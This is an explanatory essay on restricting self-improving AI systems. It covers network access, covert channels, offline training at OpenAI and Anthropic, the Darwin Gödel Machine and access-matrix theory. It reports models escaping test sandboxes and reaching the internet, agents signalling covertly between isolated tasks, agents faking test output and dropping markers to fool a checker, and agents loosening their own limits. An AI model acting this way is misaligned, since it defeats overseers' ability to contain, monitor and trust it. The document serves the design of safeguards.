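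Good performance makes operators less likely to question an AI. During a tornado watch in the American Midwest, Google's cooling AI chose settings that operators found counterintuitive but that proved, on closer scrutiny, to be right for saving energy, according to Structured Cabling News' *Google is Switching to a Self-Driving Data Center Management System* (2018). After a few such episodes, a reasonable operator will start to defer to the AI. CISA and its partners warn that operators who rely on AI can miss what it misses and lose the skills to run the plant manually. Such operators are the least prepared to object when the AI gives a rare bad instruction.

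Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people may delegate a great deal to an AI and still keep effective decision rights and the option of replacing the system. An individual operator has an effective right to decide only if they know enough to recognise a bad instruction, have enough time to think about it, and face no penalty for refusing. An employer can test for this by occasionally slipping in an instruction that the operator ought to reject, with the equipment disconnected. If the operator approves it, the employer should classify the system as operating without human approval.

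## Network access

A ban on physical control depends partly on what a system can reach over a network, because many machines, including Google's cooling equipment, receive commands that way. A system with network access could also reach other people's computers, rented processors that could run a copy of a model, and the internal systems where a developer keeps its models.

A system has network access when it can exchange data with computers outside its sandbox without a person deciding on each transfer. This definition covers very different connections, so a rule has to specify which way data may flow, which computers the system may connect to, and what stands between them.

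### Direction, reach and mediation

Network access can let a system send data, receive it, or both. Sending is the more obvious danger because a system needs it to attack another computer or copy itself there. But receiving also matters for a self-improving component, because what it receives may become training data for its successor. A web page can contain false information or instructions that someone wrote to mislead an AI. The component may also find the answers to the tests people use to score it.

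Network access determines which computers a system can contact. For a self-improving component, the developer's internal network may be more important than the internet, which gets the most attention. The internal network usually holds the tests that score the component's changes, the logs of its actions and the settings that limit its access. A component that could alter these could undo the other restrictions. The self-improving component may also be able to contact AI agents with wider access and ask them to do things it cannot do itself.

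Mediation takes four main forms.

| Form | What the system can reach | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Live | Any address, at any time | Anything the network allows |
| Allowlist | Only the destinations people have listed | Misuse of a listed destination, or of whatever that destination can reach |
| Stored copy | Material people copied in beforehand | The copy is out of date or contains harmful material |
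| None | Only the files in the sandbox at the start | People carry harmful results out themselves |

A rule on network access has to specify the form of six possible connections, because a component could send data to or receive it from the internet, the internal network and other agents. For example, a component might have a stored copy of the web, no means of sending anything to the internet, an allowlist for the internal network and no contact with other agents. Some people would call this "no network access", while others would reserve the phrase for something much stricter.

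### Why "air gap" is too vague

An air gap originally meant that a computer had no cable or wireless link to any other. People now also use the term loosely for systems cut off from the internet but still connected to an internal network.

Large AI models can hardly be air-gapped in the original sense. They run on many machines that exchange data, and the sandbox in which a model's code runs is often separate from those machines. Under Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), evaluators should by default test models' hacking skills in a sandbox with no internet access. The sandbox's only outside connection is to the model's own API (the interface software uses to send the model requests and get its answers). Supervision may need connections too. According to Constantin's *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training* (2026), OpenAI cannot yet isolate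 its frontier training completely because tests need some outside links to run and to be observable.

The term "network access" also doesn't distinguish between sending and receiving data. Anthropic has set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, but this setting doesn't cover inbound traffic. "By default" also implies that someone can make exceptions, and a rule has to specify who.

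Another problem is that "air-gapped" describes a set-up without forbidding anything, and the description may be false. In incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude models reached the internet from a test environment that was supposed to have no access. Anthropic now asks evaluators to verify the isolation before every evaluation, and to give the model an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than a description of its environment ("You do not have internet access"). If the description is wrong, the model has no instruction to stay offline.

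### The confinement problem

Even a perfect air gap would not stop all information leaks. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how to run a program so that it cannot pass information to anyone except its user. He was thinking of a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and does not want the program's owner to learn what the data contain.

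A program can leak information even after its obvious connections are closed, because running it affects its surroundings in ways that nobody designed for communication. Anyone who can observe these effects may learn something from them. Lampson called such routes covert channels. Similarly, a household electricity meter is meant to measure consumption, but someone who reads it regularly can tell when the family is on holiday.

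"No connection" and "no outward influence" are therefore different rules. An inspector can check that a system has no connection by examining equipment and settings. To check that it has no outward influence, the inspector would have to list every effect the system has on anything observable, and could never be sure the list was complete. This difficulty has already arisen in practice. Constantin reports that when OpenAI had its strongest models test its new defences in autumn 2026, some agents exchanged signals between tasks that should have had no contact. The company responded by monitoring for such signals.

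A ban on outward influence would also defeat the purpose of a self-improving component, which is to produce a successor that people will use. A component that selects the next model's training data affects everyone who later relies on that model, even if the component never had a network connection. Preventing this would require using nothing the component produces, which would leave no reason to run it.

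A workable red line therefore has to forbid connections and rely on monitoring and review to deal with covert channels and finished work. Such a red line is still worth having, because a system without a connection cannot quickly do much to the outside world unaided, but its supporters should not promise that nothing will get out.

### OpenAI takes training offline

The best evidence on what banning connections involves comes from two developers that cut live internet access in October 2026. OpenAI had started tightening its controls that summer, after its models, during a test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the immediate response. In its research clusters, the company stopped running frontier models on any job that could execute code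 or use tools with possible internet access. It fairly quickly restored a limited way to execute code, then examined the jobs one at a time before letting them resume. A model in training still got onto the internet on 20 September, and OpenAI paused its top training work for 11 days.

On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* announced a new rule that removed live web access from all training of the company's most advanced models. The models now browse and search a cached copy of the web, made up of pages saved earlier. The post also covers the environments in which OpenAI evaluates these models, but not its customer products. One reason for treating research separately is that a model in development may not have finished its safety training. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company had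 by then resumed both internal use of its most advanced models and reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success.

According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), OpenAI justified the change by citing the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and internet infrastructure security. It intends to keep training offline until better safeguards exist. The rule is conditional, since OpenAI expects to lift it, but for now it works much like a prohibition.

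A training job at OpenAI stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese report on the company's November update. OpenAI can also order a research job to halt, which ends the model's output within 35 seconds. The procedure was much slower in August, when an hour could pass before a job stopped. OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flagged concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the job if they could not.

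A connection of one gigabit per second can carry more than four gigabytes in 35 seconds. Those 35 seconds start when someone gives the order to stop, which may be well after the model got out. Stopping quickly limits the damage from a connection that should not exist, but is a poor substitute for removing it.

OpenAI has only partly described the burden of its new security standards. In August it wrote that meeting them had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold. Monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitored. Testing the new defences in the autumn took hundreds of billions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Most of these resources went to better isolation and monitoring in general,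 so the figures do not show the effect of losing live web access separately. It may have been a small part of the total, since the models could still practise search on the cached web.

The rule only partly limits self-improvement, because it isolates the new model during training, while the model doing the improving is often a finished one that researchers use as a coding agent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the November update, treats such internal use as a separate stage and emphasises alignment tests and close monitoring for it. Unless another rule prevents it, a model could be trained offline and then go online to help build its successor.

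### Anthropic takes evaluations offline

On 9 October, two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes cases in which Claude did things online that it should not have done. The company considered the real-world impact minimal. It also cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) adds that the cut applies to all internal evaluations and will last until Anthropic is confident that it can control its agents. The company acknowledged that its alignment training is not yet good enough for skills such as search and computer use.

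Anthropic could already stop evaluations that went wrong. Since August, an automatic classifier has monitored for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly obtaining internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This should be faster than halting a job after the model has got online, though it only helps if the classifier detects the attempt.

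The two companies' rules restrict different parts of the self-improvement loop. Anthropic's rule cuts access during evaluations, where people find out what a model can do and how it behaves, so they get poorer information about the model. OpenAI's rule affects how the model is made and may leave it less skilled at using the real web. Anthropic's rule has much the same gap as OpenAI's, because Claude does a large share of the company's programming outside evaluations. Anthropic's October report covers unintended actions during that kind of internal use, but the rule does not.

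Neither rule mentions self-improvement, but two competitors gave up live access within weeks of each other though no law required it. This suggests that the disadvantage is tolerable, at least for a while. However, both acted after embarrassing incidents, and both remain free to reconnect when they judge it safe.

### What is lost offline

Current information is the easiest thing to replace when a component has no live web access. A stored copy of the web goes out of date, so a component trying to speed up training code would miss a method published last week. Developers can refresh the copy regularly and screen what they add. Using the same copy for successive tests also makes it easier to tell whether a component has improved. If it searches the live web and scores higher in November than in October, it may have improved or it may have found better pages.

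Software packages are harder to replace. Like human programmers, coding agents download ready-made components from public collections rather than write everything themselves. A developer can keep an internal copy of these collections and check packages for malicious code before adding them, but has to guess which packages the agents will need.

Anthropic warns that when a test target is offline or a task is impossible, agents often look for other ways to succeed, which makes them more likely to exceed their permissions. It also found that faulty training tasks, including those a model can solve only by cheating, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. In one experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating. In later simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training,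 and several of Anthropic's public models, did not behave nearly as badly.

These tasks were flawed because models could cheat on them, not because they lacked a network connection, so the experiment does not measure the effect of going offline. But it suggests that before developers disconnect tasks designed for the live web, they should check that each task will still be solvable and repair or remove those that won't be.

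The most serious loss is realistic testing. A saved page cannot take an order or reject a password, so it reveals little about how a model would treat a working website. Developers can build imitation sites, but a model may then learn to assume that the sites it visits are imitations. Something like this may have contributed to the July incidents. People had told the models that their surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic's preliminary view is that the models may have interpreted evidence of the real internet to fit that belief. A model that has practised for months on imitation websites could make the same mistake after its release.

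This matters much less for a self-improving component that will never go online. Even work on live systems does not always require the internet. An allowlist on the internal network could be enough for a task like Claude's diagnosis of the crashing training jobs at Anthropic. The pressure to restore live access will probably come mainly from products, because both companies sell models that search the web and operate computers for customers. Developers could reduce this pressure by using separate models for products and for AI development, but then they could not use their best commercial model to build its successor, or would at least have to keep the copies that do this work offline.

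### Borderline cases

Browsing the live internet involves sending as well as receiving, because a request for a page is a message to the computer that holds it, and the website may act on that message. Tools for looking things up can also do more than their designers intended. In one of the cases Anthropic reported in October, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. A ban on sending therefore has to cover live browsing, even if the developer calls it read-only. The ban still allows searching a stored copy, provided that the copy is inside the boundary and does not fetch missing pages from outside.

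The system has no network access if a person decides each time whether to upload its output. As with physical control, approval without scrutiny does not count. If the person uploads everything without looking, the system effectively has a slow network connection.

What the person uploads also matters, because a report has no further effects unless people act on it, while a program may keep running, contact other computers and send results back. A helper program that a self-improving component wrote is one of its successors, so a ban that covers successors would forbid running it on a connected machine, even if someone had read the code carefully first. But a successor may also be a new commercial model that developers will want to put online, and a ban that applied to every successor forever would prevent them from releasing anything that AI helped to build. The ban needs to define when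 a successor leaves the self-improvement loop and becomes an ordinary product, and to require a review at that point by people who did not rely on the component's assessment of the successor's safety.

The last case is a service inside the boundary that has its own network connection, such as an internal package collection that fetches missing software from the internet on request. Using such a service counts as network access because the component's requests cause messages to go out and bring new material in, even though the component has no direct connection. If people fill the collection on their own schedule and the component cannot trigger a download, the collection is a stored copy and using it does not count. Lampson recognised in 1973 that a confined program can safely call another program only if that program is trustworthy or also confined.

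OpenAI's August standard goes further and covers the case where a model takes over a supposedly safe service. The company designed its controls so that breaking into one job or supporting service would not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. It also began removing potentially vulnerable shared services. For a self-improving component, the same check has to include other AI agents. If the component can send requests to another person's coding assistant that can browse the web, it has network access through that assistant.

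## Unrestricted code execution

A component that improves software has to run it, so a red line can forbid only *unrestricted* execution. The red line needs a definition of "unrestricted" that an inspector can apply.

"Freedom to run any code" can mean either what a programming language can express or what a running program may access. Python, for example, is Turing-complete, so a Python program can in principle perform any computation that a computer can. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) notes that this gives its self-improving coding agent "the potential to build any computable machine". The operating system still limits which files such a program can open.

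The red line limits what the AI's code can reach. Restricting the programming language would achieve little, since nearly every general-purpose language is Turing-complete and one short command can delete a company's files. Mathematicians proved decades ago that, for languages this powerful, no general method can work out from a program's text everything the program will do. Reviewers therefore cannot reliably sort safe code from dangerous code in advance, and the limits have to hold whatever the code does.

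### Four measures of restriction

| Measure | Restricted | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|
| Privileges on the machine | An ordinary user inside a sandbox | Administrator of the machine that hosts the sandbox |
| Resources and time | Fixed caps on processors, memory, spending and running time | The code can run indefinitely or start more copies of itself |
| Reachable files and services | Only those that people have listed | Whatever the machine can reach, including stored passwords |
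| Power over the protected part | None | The code can change the tests, limits, logs or settings that govern it |

The protected part consists of the tests, limits, logs and settings that a self-improving component must not be able to change. A component's execution is restricted if people have set a definite limit on each of the first three measures and the component has no power over the protected part. Otherwise, it is unrestricted. The definition is strict because a component can often use one gap to get around the other limits. For example, a component with administrator rights on the host machine can usually lift every other limit, and one that can edit its own time limit is not effectively bound by it.

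A limit can also be definite but too generous to matter, such as a cap of a million processors for a year. A rule therefore needs to give figures or name a person who sets them for each job. Time caps save money, and they also let people look at one round's result before the next round starts.

The limits also have to apply to successors. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, by Google researchers Shah and Kathrotia (2026), studies agents that rewrite their own harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions. The paper proposes that a modified harness should never be able to grant itself broader access to files, networks or other programs than its parent had.

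### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine shows how much self-improvement is possible within such limits. The Japanese company Sakana AI built it with researchers at the University of British Columbia. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests its changes instead.

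The system starts with a single coding agent, made up of a language model and Python code. The code gives the model its instructions and two tools, one that runs commands and one that views and edits files. The system rewrites the Python code but not the model.

In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those that score well and have few offspring. The parent examines logs of its own performance, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code, which creates a new agent. The new agent first attempts 10 coding tasks, to check that it can still edit code, and then 50 more. On SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in Python projects, an agent goes on to a set of 200 tasks if it solves over 40% of these 60 and ranks among the best two so far. The system discards agents that can no longer edit code and archives the others, even those that score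 worse than their parents.

After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the score on SWE-bench had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes were mundane. For example, the agent could now replace one passage in a file instead of overwriting the whole file, and could make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. Progress was slower in a comparison run where the original agent made all the changes, which suggests that better agents were also better at improving themselves.

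Zhang and her colleagues ran everything in sandboxes, with a strict time limit on each execution, limited network access and no way to modify the host machine. The agents could not change how the system chose parents or maintained the archive. The researchers monitored the changes and found cheating, but nothing harmful or malicious.

According to Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, the model sometimes wrote imitation test output showing passing results without running any tests. This output entered the log that the agent consulted later, so the agent treated its untested code as tested.

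The researchers then asked the system to fix this problem. The agent's code inserted a marker whenever the agent really used a tool, and a hidden checker searched the model's own text for these markers, since any that appeared there had to be fake. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating, after a series of changes that included deleting made-up tool use from the output. Another disobeyed its instructions and stopped writing the markers, so the checker found none and gave it a perfect score after only two changes.

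The agent could not see or edit the checker, but the checker relied on records that the agent's own code produced. The protected part therefore has to include both the tests and the records they read. Sakana AI credits the archive, which recorded every change, with exposing the trick. The agent cheated more often when the researchers did not hide the checking code.

### What its successors may change

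*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, lists several systems in the same tradition as the Darwin Gödel Machine, such as the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges agents partly by how their descendants perform. The most useful comparison is with DGM-Hyperagents, which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues built directly on the Darwin Gödel Machine (*Hyperagents*, 2026). The original system used a fixed, handwritten procedure to turn test results into an instruction for the next change. A hyperagent can rewrite that procedure, so it can also improve the way it chooses changes to itself.

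This seems to help. Hyperagents that had practised on reviewing papers and training simulated robots went on to produce programs that grade mathematical proofs. Within 50 rounds, the best of these programs agreed with human graders 63% of the time, while those from an unpractised hyperagent typically scored zero. Some of that gap comes from learning to give answers in the required format.

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes another system, a research agent, that has the most explicit boundary. The agent's editable "genome" contains its prompts, tools, memory and procedure for proposing changes. A "kernel" that the agent cannot write to contains everything that would let it change its own grade. The kernel rejects any proposal that alters a kernel file by even one byte. It also tests each change on two sets of tasks and rejects those that clearly reduce performance on either set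 or cost over 1.5 times as much to run. Changes that produce suspiciously large gains are held for human review.

| Measure | Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) | DGM-Hyperagents (2026) | Infinity Machine (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileges | Sandbox, no changes to the host | Sandbox with a restricted workspace | New sandbox for each agent, with read-only system files |
| Resources and time | Time limit on each execution | Limits on time, memory and computing | About an hour and, by default, $4 per run |
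| Files and services | Limited network access | Copies of software packages, no general internet access | Network off by default, on for choosing and auditing problems |
| Fixed parts | Archive and choice of parents | Scoring, task data, the model, number of rounds and choice of parents | Scoring, hidden test data, archive, budget and policy checks |

The newer systems can rewrite more of themselves than the Darwin Gödel Machine could, but their developers don't let them change how they are scored. This restriction has barely been tested in the Infinity Machine, because only one self-written change went through the full process, and the kernel rejected it as too expensive. Ganesan made the most important changes to the system by hand.

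### Why tests, limits and logs need protection

A component that can edit its tests may end up with easier ones even without aiming to cheat, because the loop keeps whatever scores highest. Shah and Kathrotia cite audits in which self-improving agents frequently weakened tests or edited scoring scripts that they had permission to change. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends that no changeable component should both propose a change and judge it. In one robot-learning system it describes, a saved checker was wrong about 91% of the later attempts it passed.

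An experiment by Shah and Kathrotia shows why limits need protection too. Gemini models rewrote the harness of a bug-fixing agent that could take at most 12 turns per task. When the models could rewrite everything at once, they raised the limit to 28. The agent's success rate on 40 new tasks rose from 5% to 42.5%, but it used nearly four times as many tokens. In another version, each change had to pass outside checks that included a cap on tokens. The models again tried to raise the turn limit, and the checks rejected the change. The resulting agent solved 40% of the tasks, one fewer than the first agent, with about a tenth of the tokens. Raising the turn limit broke no rule in either version, because the limit was in code the models were supposed to edit, which made it only a starting value.

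People need logs to see what a component changed and to reverse it. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) argues that self-modification is dangerous on conventional systems because it is "invisible and irreversible". A component must be able to add log entries, so the rule should forbid only altering or deleting them. The component can also keep its own notes, such as the memory and performance tracker that the hyperagents built for themselves. These notes need no protection as long as nobody relies on them for oversight.

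Whether a component may read its tests is less obvious. The Darwin Gödel Machine's planning prompt included SWE-bench's private tests, although agents could not see them while solving the tasks. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) is stricter and requires an evaluator that the improvement procedure cannot read, train on or modify.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for this caution. It proves that no automated gate can judge every proposal correctly if the proposals can depend on the gate's decision. A component that can predict the verdict could construct a change that is good if the gate rejects it and bad if the gate accepts it, so the gate is wrong either way. The theorem does not show that real components will often find such changes. Still, a component that cannot edit its tests can exploit their weaknesses. Four times, Ganesan's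 agents exploited lenient scoring programs that they could not edit, usually within a single round.

### Who may improve the tests?

One objection to the rule is that writing better tests is part of improving AI. Fixed tests can become too easy or turn out to measure the wrong thing, and a component that cannot replace them may stop making progress. The hyperagents' performance levelled off within a few hundred rounds, and Zhang and colleagues suggest the fixed tasks and scoring may be the reason. The researchers kept these parts fixed for stability and safety, and hope to make them editable in future.

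However, a component can write a better test without having the power to adopt it. In the Infinity Machine's normal mode, an evaluator that an agent proposes has no effect until a person approves it. A component can also create extra checks for its own use. One hyperagent detected that it was recommending 99% of papers for acceptance and was right only 49% of the time. It corrected this and raised its accuracy to 63%, without any control over the official score.

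Anyone who adopts a new test has to keep old and new scores comparable. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) notes that a stricter test can make an unchanged system look riskier, while a test adapted to the system's own outputs may become too lenient. It recommends scoring saved versions of the system with both the old and new tests, and using separate tests for selecting changes and for assessing safety.

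All this takes human time, so developers will be tempted to automate approval. The Infinity Machine has a mode that replaces the person with three machine checks. In the first of three runs, the checks caught a task based on an outdated record. In another, they approved a task whose scoring was reversed, because they tested whether the scoring program accepted valid solutions but not whether it ranked better solutions higher. Such checks are a useful filter, but a person should still make the final decision.

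Keeping these parts fixed may reduce performance only slightly. In a side experiment, Zhang and her colleagues let hyperagents rewrite the method for choosing parents. The average score was 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random choice and 0.532 for the researchers' handwritten method. These differences were not statistically significant, so the experiment is no evidence that the extra freedom improved on good human design. More capable models might do better.

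### Do constraints survive repeated changes?

A small risk of losing a constraint in each round adds up over many rounds. If each round independently has a 99% chance of preserving the constraint, the chance that it survives 100 rounds is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether constraints last as a model repeatedly revises its own answers. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small language model, 189 tasks, divided equally among programming, school mathematics and answering questions truthfully. The model answered each task and then revised its answer for up to 20 cycles. Before each revision, a prompt listed any constraints it had broken, such as writing valid code or not making up facts.

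The process was designed to stop if an answer satisfied none of its constraints, if quality seemed likely to fall back, or if the answers drifted too far from the original. The researchers measured drift with a weighted index:

Drift = 0.38 × change in meaning + 0.29 × change in the distribution of answers + 0.21 × change in structure + 0.12 × change in vocabulary

Average drift stayed between 0.32 and 0.35, below the stopping threshold of 0.44. Quality rose by 18.3% in programming, 16.8% in mathematics and 3.8% in truthfulness. The model broke no constraints in programming or mathematics but broke them 170 times in the truthfulness tasks. More than half of these violations were fabrications. The model broke constraints that software can check mechanically less often than those that require judgement.

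This is weak evidence about self-improving components. The model revised its answers but never changed its own weights, code or tools, so it had no opportunity to remove a constraint. The study also had no comparison run without the safeguards, so the results do not show whether the safeguards helped. Sahoo and colleagues write that 173 of the 189 tasks converged, but give this as 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another. The missing markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine are only one case, but they are more relevant because that agent could edit its own code and broke an explicit instruction within two changes.

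### Settings, weights and unread code

Some settings files specify which commands to run or which security checks to skip, so editing one can have the same effect as editing code. Shah and Kathrotia cite research in which a few poisoned training tasks led a self-modifying agent to write permanent rules that disabled security checks in later, harmless tasks. The definition should therefore depend on what a file does. A component may edit files that determine how it works, such as its prompts and notes, as long as a log records the changes. Files that determine what it may access belong to the protected part. If one file does both, developers should split it.

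Giving an agent new weights is much like giving it new code, even though weights are just lists of numbers, because the agent turns its model's output into commands. The best agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine produced on SWE-bench solved 33% of the tasks with one model and 59.5% with another, using the same surrounding code. The ban allows a component to train new weights in a sandbox and load them into an agent, provided the new agent runs under the old limits. These limits matter more for weights than for code, because reviewers can compare two versions of a Python program and notice that some markers are missing, but they can't read changes in weights this way and have to rely on tests of behaviour.

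The last case is code that a person approves without reading. Suppose a component writes a program in its sandbox, an engineer approves it unread, and weeks later a company server runs it with administrator privileges. The component's own execution was always restricted, but the program is one of its successors, so the ban should cover it. A workable rule is that code written by a component keeps the component's limits until a person who has read and understood the code grants it more. (A component may also gain rights by getting a more privileged program to act for it, which the wording of a ban has to cover as well.)

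Reading code carefully takes a lot of time at companies where AI writes most of it. Developers can reduce this work by running most AI-written programs with narrow privileges and closely reading only the few that need more. Reversing a bad change later is a poor substitute for these precautions. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* points out that a rollback restores only the state of the computer, and by then a program with wide privileges may have sent out confidential data or shut down a machine.

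## Writing the prohibition in advance

An engineer could not configure a machine from the rule that a self-improving AI should never have network access, even if most people at the company agreed with it. A specification, written before the component runs, supplies the missing details. It states which programs count as the AI, what they may not reach (including whether the internal network is off limits), which operations are barred (including whether downloads are), who can change the rule or make exceptions, and what evidence would show compliance or a violation.

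Defining the three kinds of access settles much of what is out of reach and which operations to bar, but not who may change the rule. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder that remains a standard reference in computer security, distinguishes two arrangements. Under hierarchical control, each permission is governed by another, forming a tree with somebody at the top. Under self control, each permission names the people who may change it. Self control suits a red line better, because the person at the top of a company's tree is often an executive with commercial reasons to lift the ban. The rule can require two named people from different departments to agree to any change, and it should never list a program it binds among those who may change it.

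Compliance with a prohibition is hard to prove because it means that something did not happen. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that use AI agents, recommends keeping enough records of each consequential action to determine who authorised the work, which agent acted and what changed. Such records can reveal a violation, but an empty log may mean that nothing happened or that logging failed. Proof that the component lacked the means to break the rule is better evidence. An inspector can check the settings and also try to open a connection from inside the sandbox, which should fail.

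### Least privilege and refusal by default

Two of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles are especially useful for writing the prohibition. Under "least privilege", every program and user has only the permissions the job requires. Under "fail-safe defaults", the system refuses any access that nobody has explicitly granted.

Refusing access by default makes engineers' mistakes easier to notice. If an engineer forgets to grant a permission that a program needs, the program stops working and somebody complains, but a forgotten prohibition breaks nothing and may go unnoticed for years. Default refusal matters more for a self-improving component, which may write tools that did not exist when people drew up the rule. A list of permitted tools excludes these new tools automatically, while a list of forbidden tools would omit them.

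A red line limits the component's permissions whatever the task. Least privilege can't serve as a red line because it depends on the task. If a manager assigns the component a task that requires the internet, least privilege supports granting the connection. Within the limit set by the red line, least privilege keeps the component's permissions to the minimum the task requires.

Permissions can also add up to something nobody approved. OpenAI's guide describes a hypothetical agent that processes invoices and notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse. The agent is allowed to pay this supplier, and the amount is within its limit, so it tries to renew. But renewing means signing a contract, which wasn't part of its task. The guide recommends tying permissions to the task and requiring separate approval for new commitments.

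### The access matrix

Computer scientists describe permissions with an access matrix, a table with a row for each subject (a program or person that can act) and a column for each object (anything a subject can act on). Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object, such as the right to read or run it. Subjects also have columns, because one program may be able to control another.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, added rules for how the matrix changes. Their system has a fixed set of commands. Each checks for certain rights and, if they are present, carries out one or more of six operations: entering or deleting a right in a cell, and creating or destroying a subject or an object. In one of their examples, a process called Sam creates two files, Code and Data. Because Sam owns them, the commands let it give another process, Joe, the right to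 run Code and read Data.

An access matrix shows what each subject may do now, but a rule containing the word "never" covers every matrix that the commands could later produce, whatever order they run in.

### Why no procedure can check every "never"

Harrison and colleagues proved that no procedure can decide, for every set of commands and every starting matrix, whether a right could ever appear in a cell that lacked it.

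The proof by Harrison and colleagues uses permissions to simulate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape and can perform any computation. Each cell of the tape is represented by a subject, and the symbol in it by a right that the subject has over itself. Another right marks the machine's position and current state. Each step of the machine becomes a command that deletes some rights and adds others. When the machine reaches unused tape, a command creates a new subject. One right appears only if the machine reaches its final state. A procedure that could always predict whether a right will appear could therefore predict whether any computation will finish, and mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no procedure can do that.

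The 1976 theorem concerns whether a right could appear anywhere it didn't already exist. A red line concerns the more specific question of whether a given component could acquire a given right over a given object. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, proved that no general procedure can decide this either. They also corrected two errors in the original paper, neither of which affects the main theorem.

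Some systems can still be checked despite the theorem. Harrison and colleagues compare it to the result that no procedure can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, even though people have proved that the grammars of particular programming languages are not. Similarly, a developer may be able to prove that a particular system will never give a component network access, but cannot count on such a proof for whatever system its engineers build.

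### Systems that people can check

Some permanent prohibitions are easy to verify. In an example from Tripunitara and Li, the only command that gives anyone the right to read a file requires the giver to have that right already. Nobody has it at the start, so nobody can ever get it.

Researchers have looked for classes of systems in which a procedure can always answer the question. Purdue University's lecture *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model* says the question remains undecidable even if a system forbids deletion and destruction, so that rights only accumulate. According to the course slides *Decidability* (2014), it becomes decidable if each command in such a system also checks only one condition.

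| Restriction on the system | Can a procedure always decide? | Cost of the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | None |
| Rights only accumulate | No | Nobody can withdraw access |
| Rights only accumulate, and each command checks one condition | Yes | Nobody can withdraw access, and commands cannot require two rights at once |
| Each command performs one operation | Yes | Too simple for real systems, where even creating a file and becoming its owner takes two |
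| Commands cannot create anything | Yes, but perhaps far too slowly | No new programs or files |
| Take-grant rules | Yes, in time proportional to the system's size | Rights can spread only in fixed ways |

The take-grant model is the most useful of these for writing a red line. It represents the matrix as a network whose arrows are rights. A subject with the "take" right over another can acquire any right the other has, and a subject with the "grant" right over another can give it any of its own rights. Subjects can also create new subjects and objects or remove rights. Because existing rights spread only through taking and granting, an inspector can look for a chain of take and grant arrows between the component and anything that can connect to the internet. If there is no chain, the component cannot acquire the right to connect, however many new programs it creates.

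In *Verified Protection Model of the seL4 Microkernel*, Elkaduwe, Klein and Elphinstone applied a variant of this model to seL4, a small operating-system core designed for security. Their variant has no take right, and a program needs an explicit right to create anything. They proved that the question is decidable for this variant and checked the proof with software.

Each of the decidable systems limits programs' freedom to create subjects, the rules by which they can pass on rights, or both. A developer who wants a "never" that inspectors can reliably check therefore has to set at least one of these limits, and preferably both. A self-improving component that can start new programs and write their permissions has neither.

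Inspectors also have to decide which subjects to trust. If the matrix includes an administrator who can grant network access, the component could get it through the administrator. Harrison and colleagues suggest removing reliable subjects from the matrix first, so that the analysis shows whether the component could get access without their help. But the analysis doesn't show whether an administrator will approve a bad request, and an inspector who removes an AI reviewer from the matrix is assuming that the reviewer is reliable.

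### A worked example

Suppose a company uses a program, the scheduler, to assign computing jobs to machines in a data centre. Another component, the tuner, improves the scheduler and also rewrites its own search code between rounds. It sends each new version to a build service, which compiles and tests it. The build service has internet access because it has to download software packages. If a new scheduler performs well, a release engineer reads the code and installs it. A safety team looks after the tests and permissions.

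The company's first rule is "The tuner may not connect to the internet." Its access matrix looks like this, with a dash for an empty cell:

| | Working files | Tests and limits | Logs | Build service | Live scheduler | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tuner** | Read, write | – | Add | Submit code | – | **–** |
| **Build service** | Read | Read | Add | – | – | Connect |
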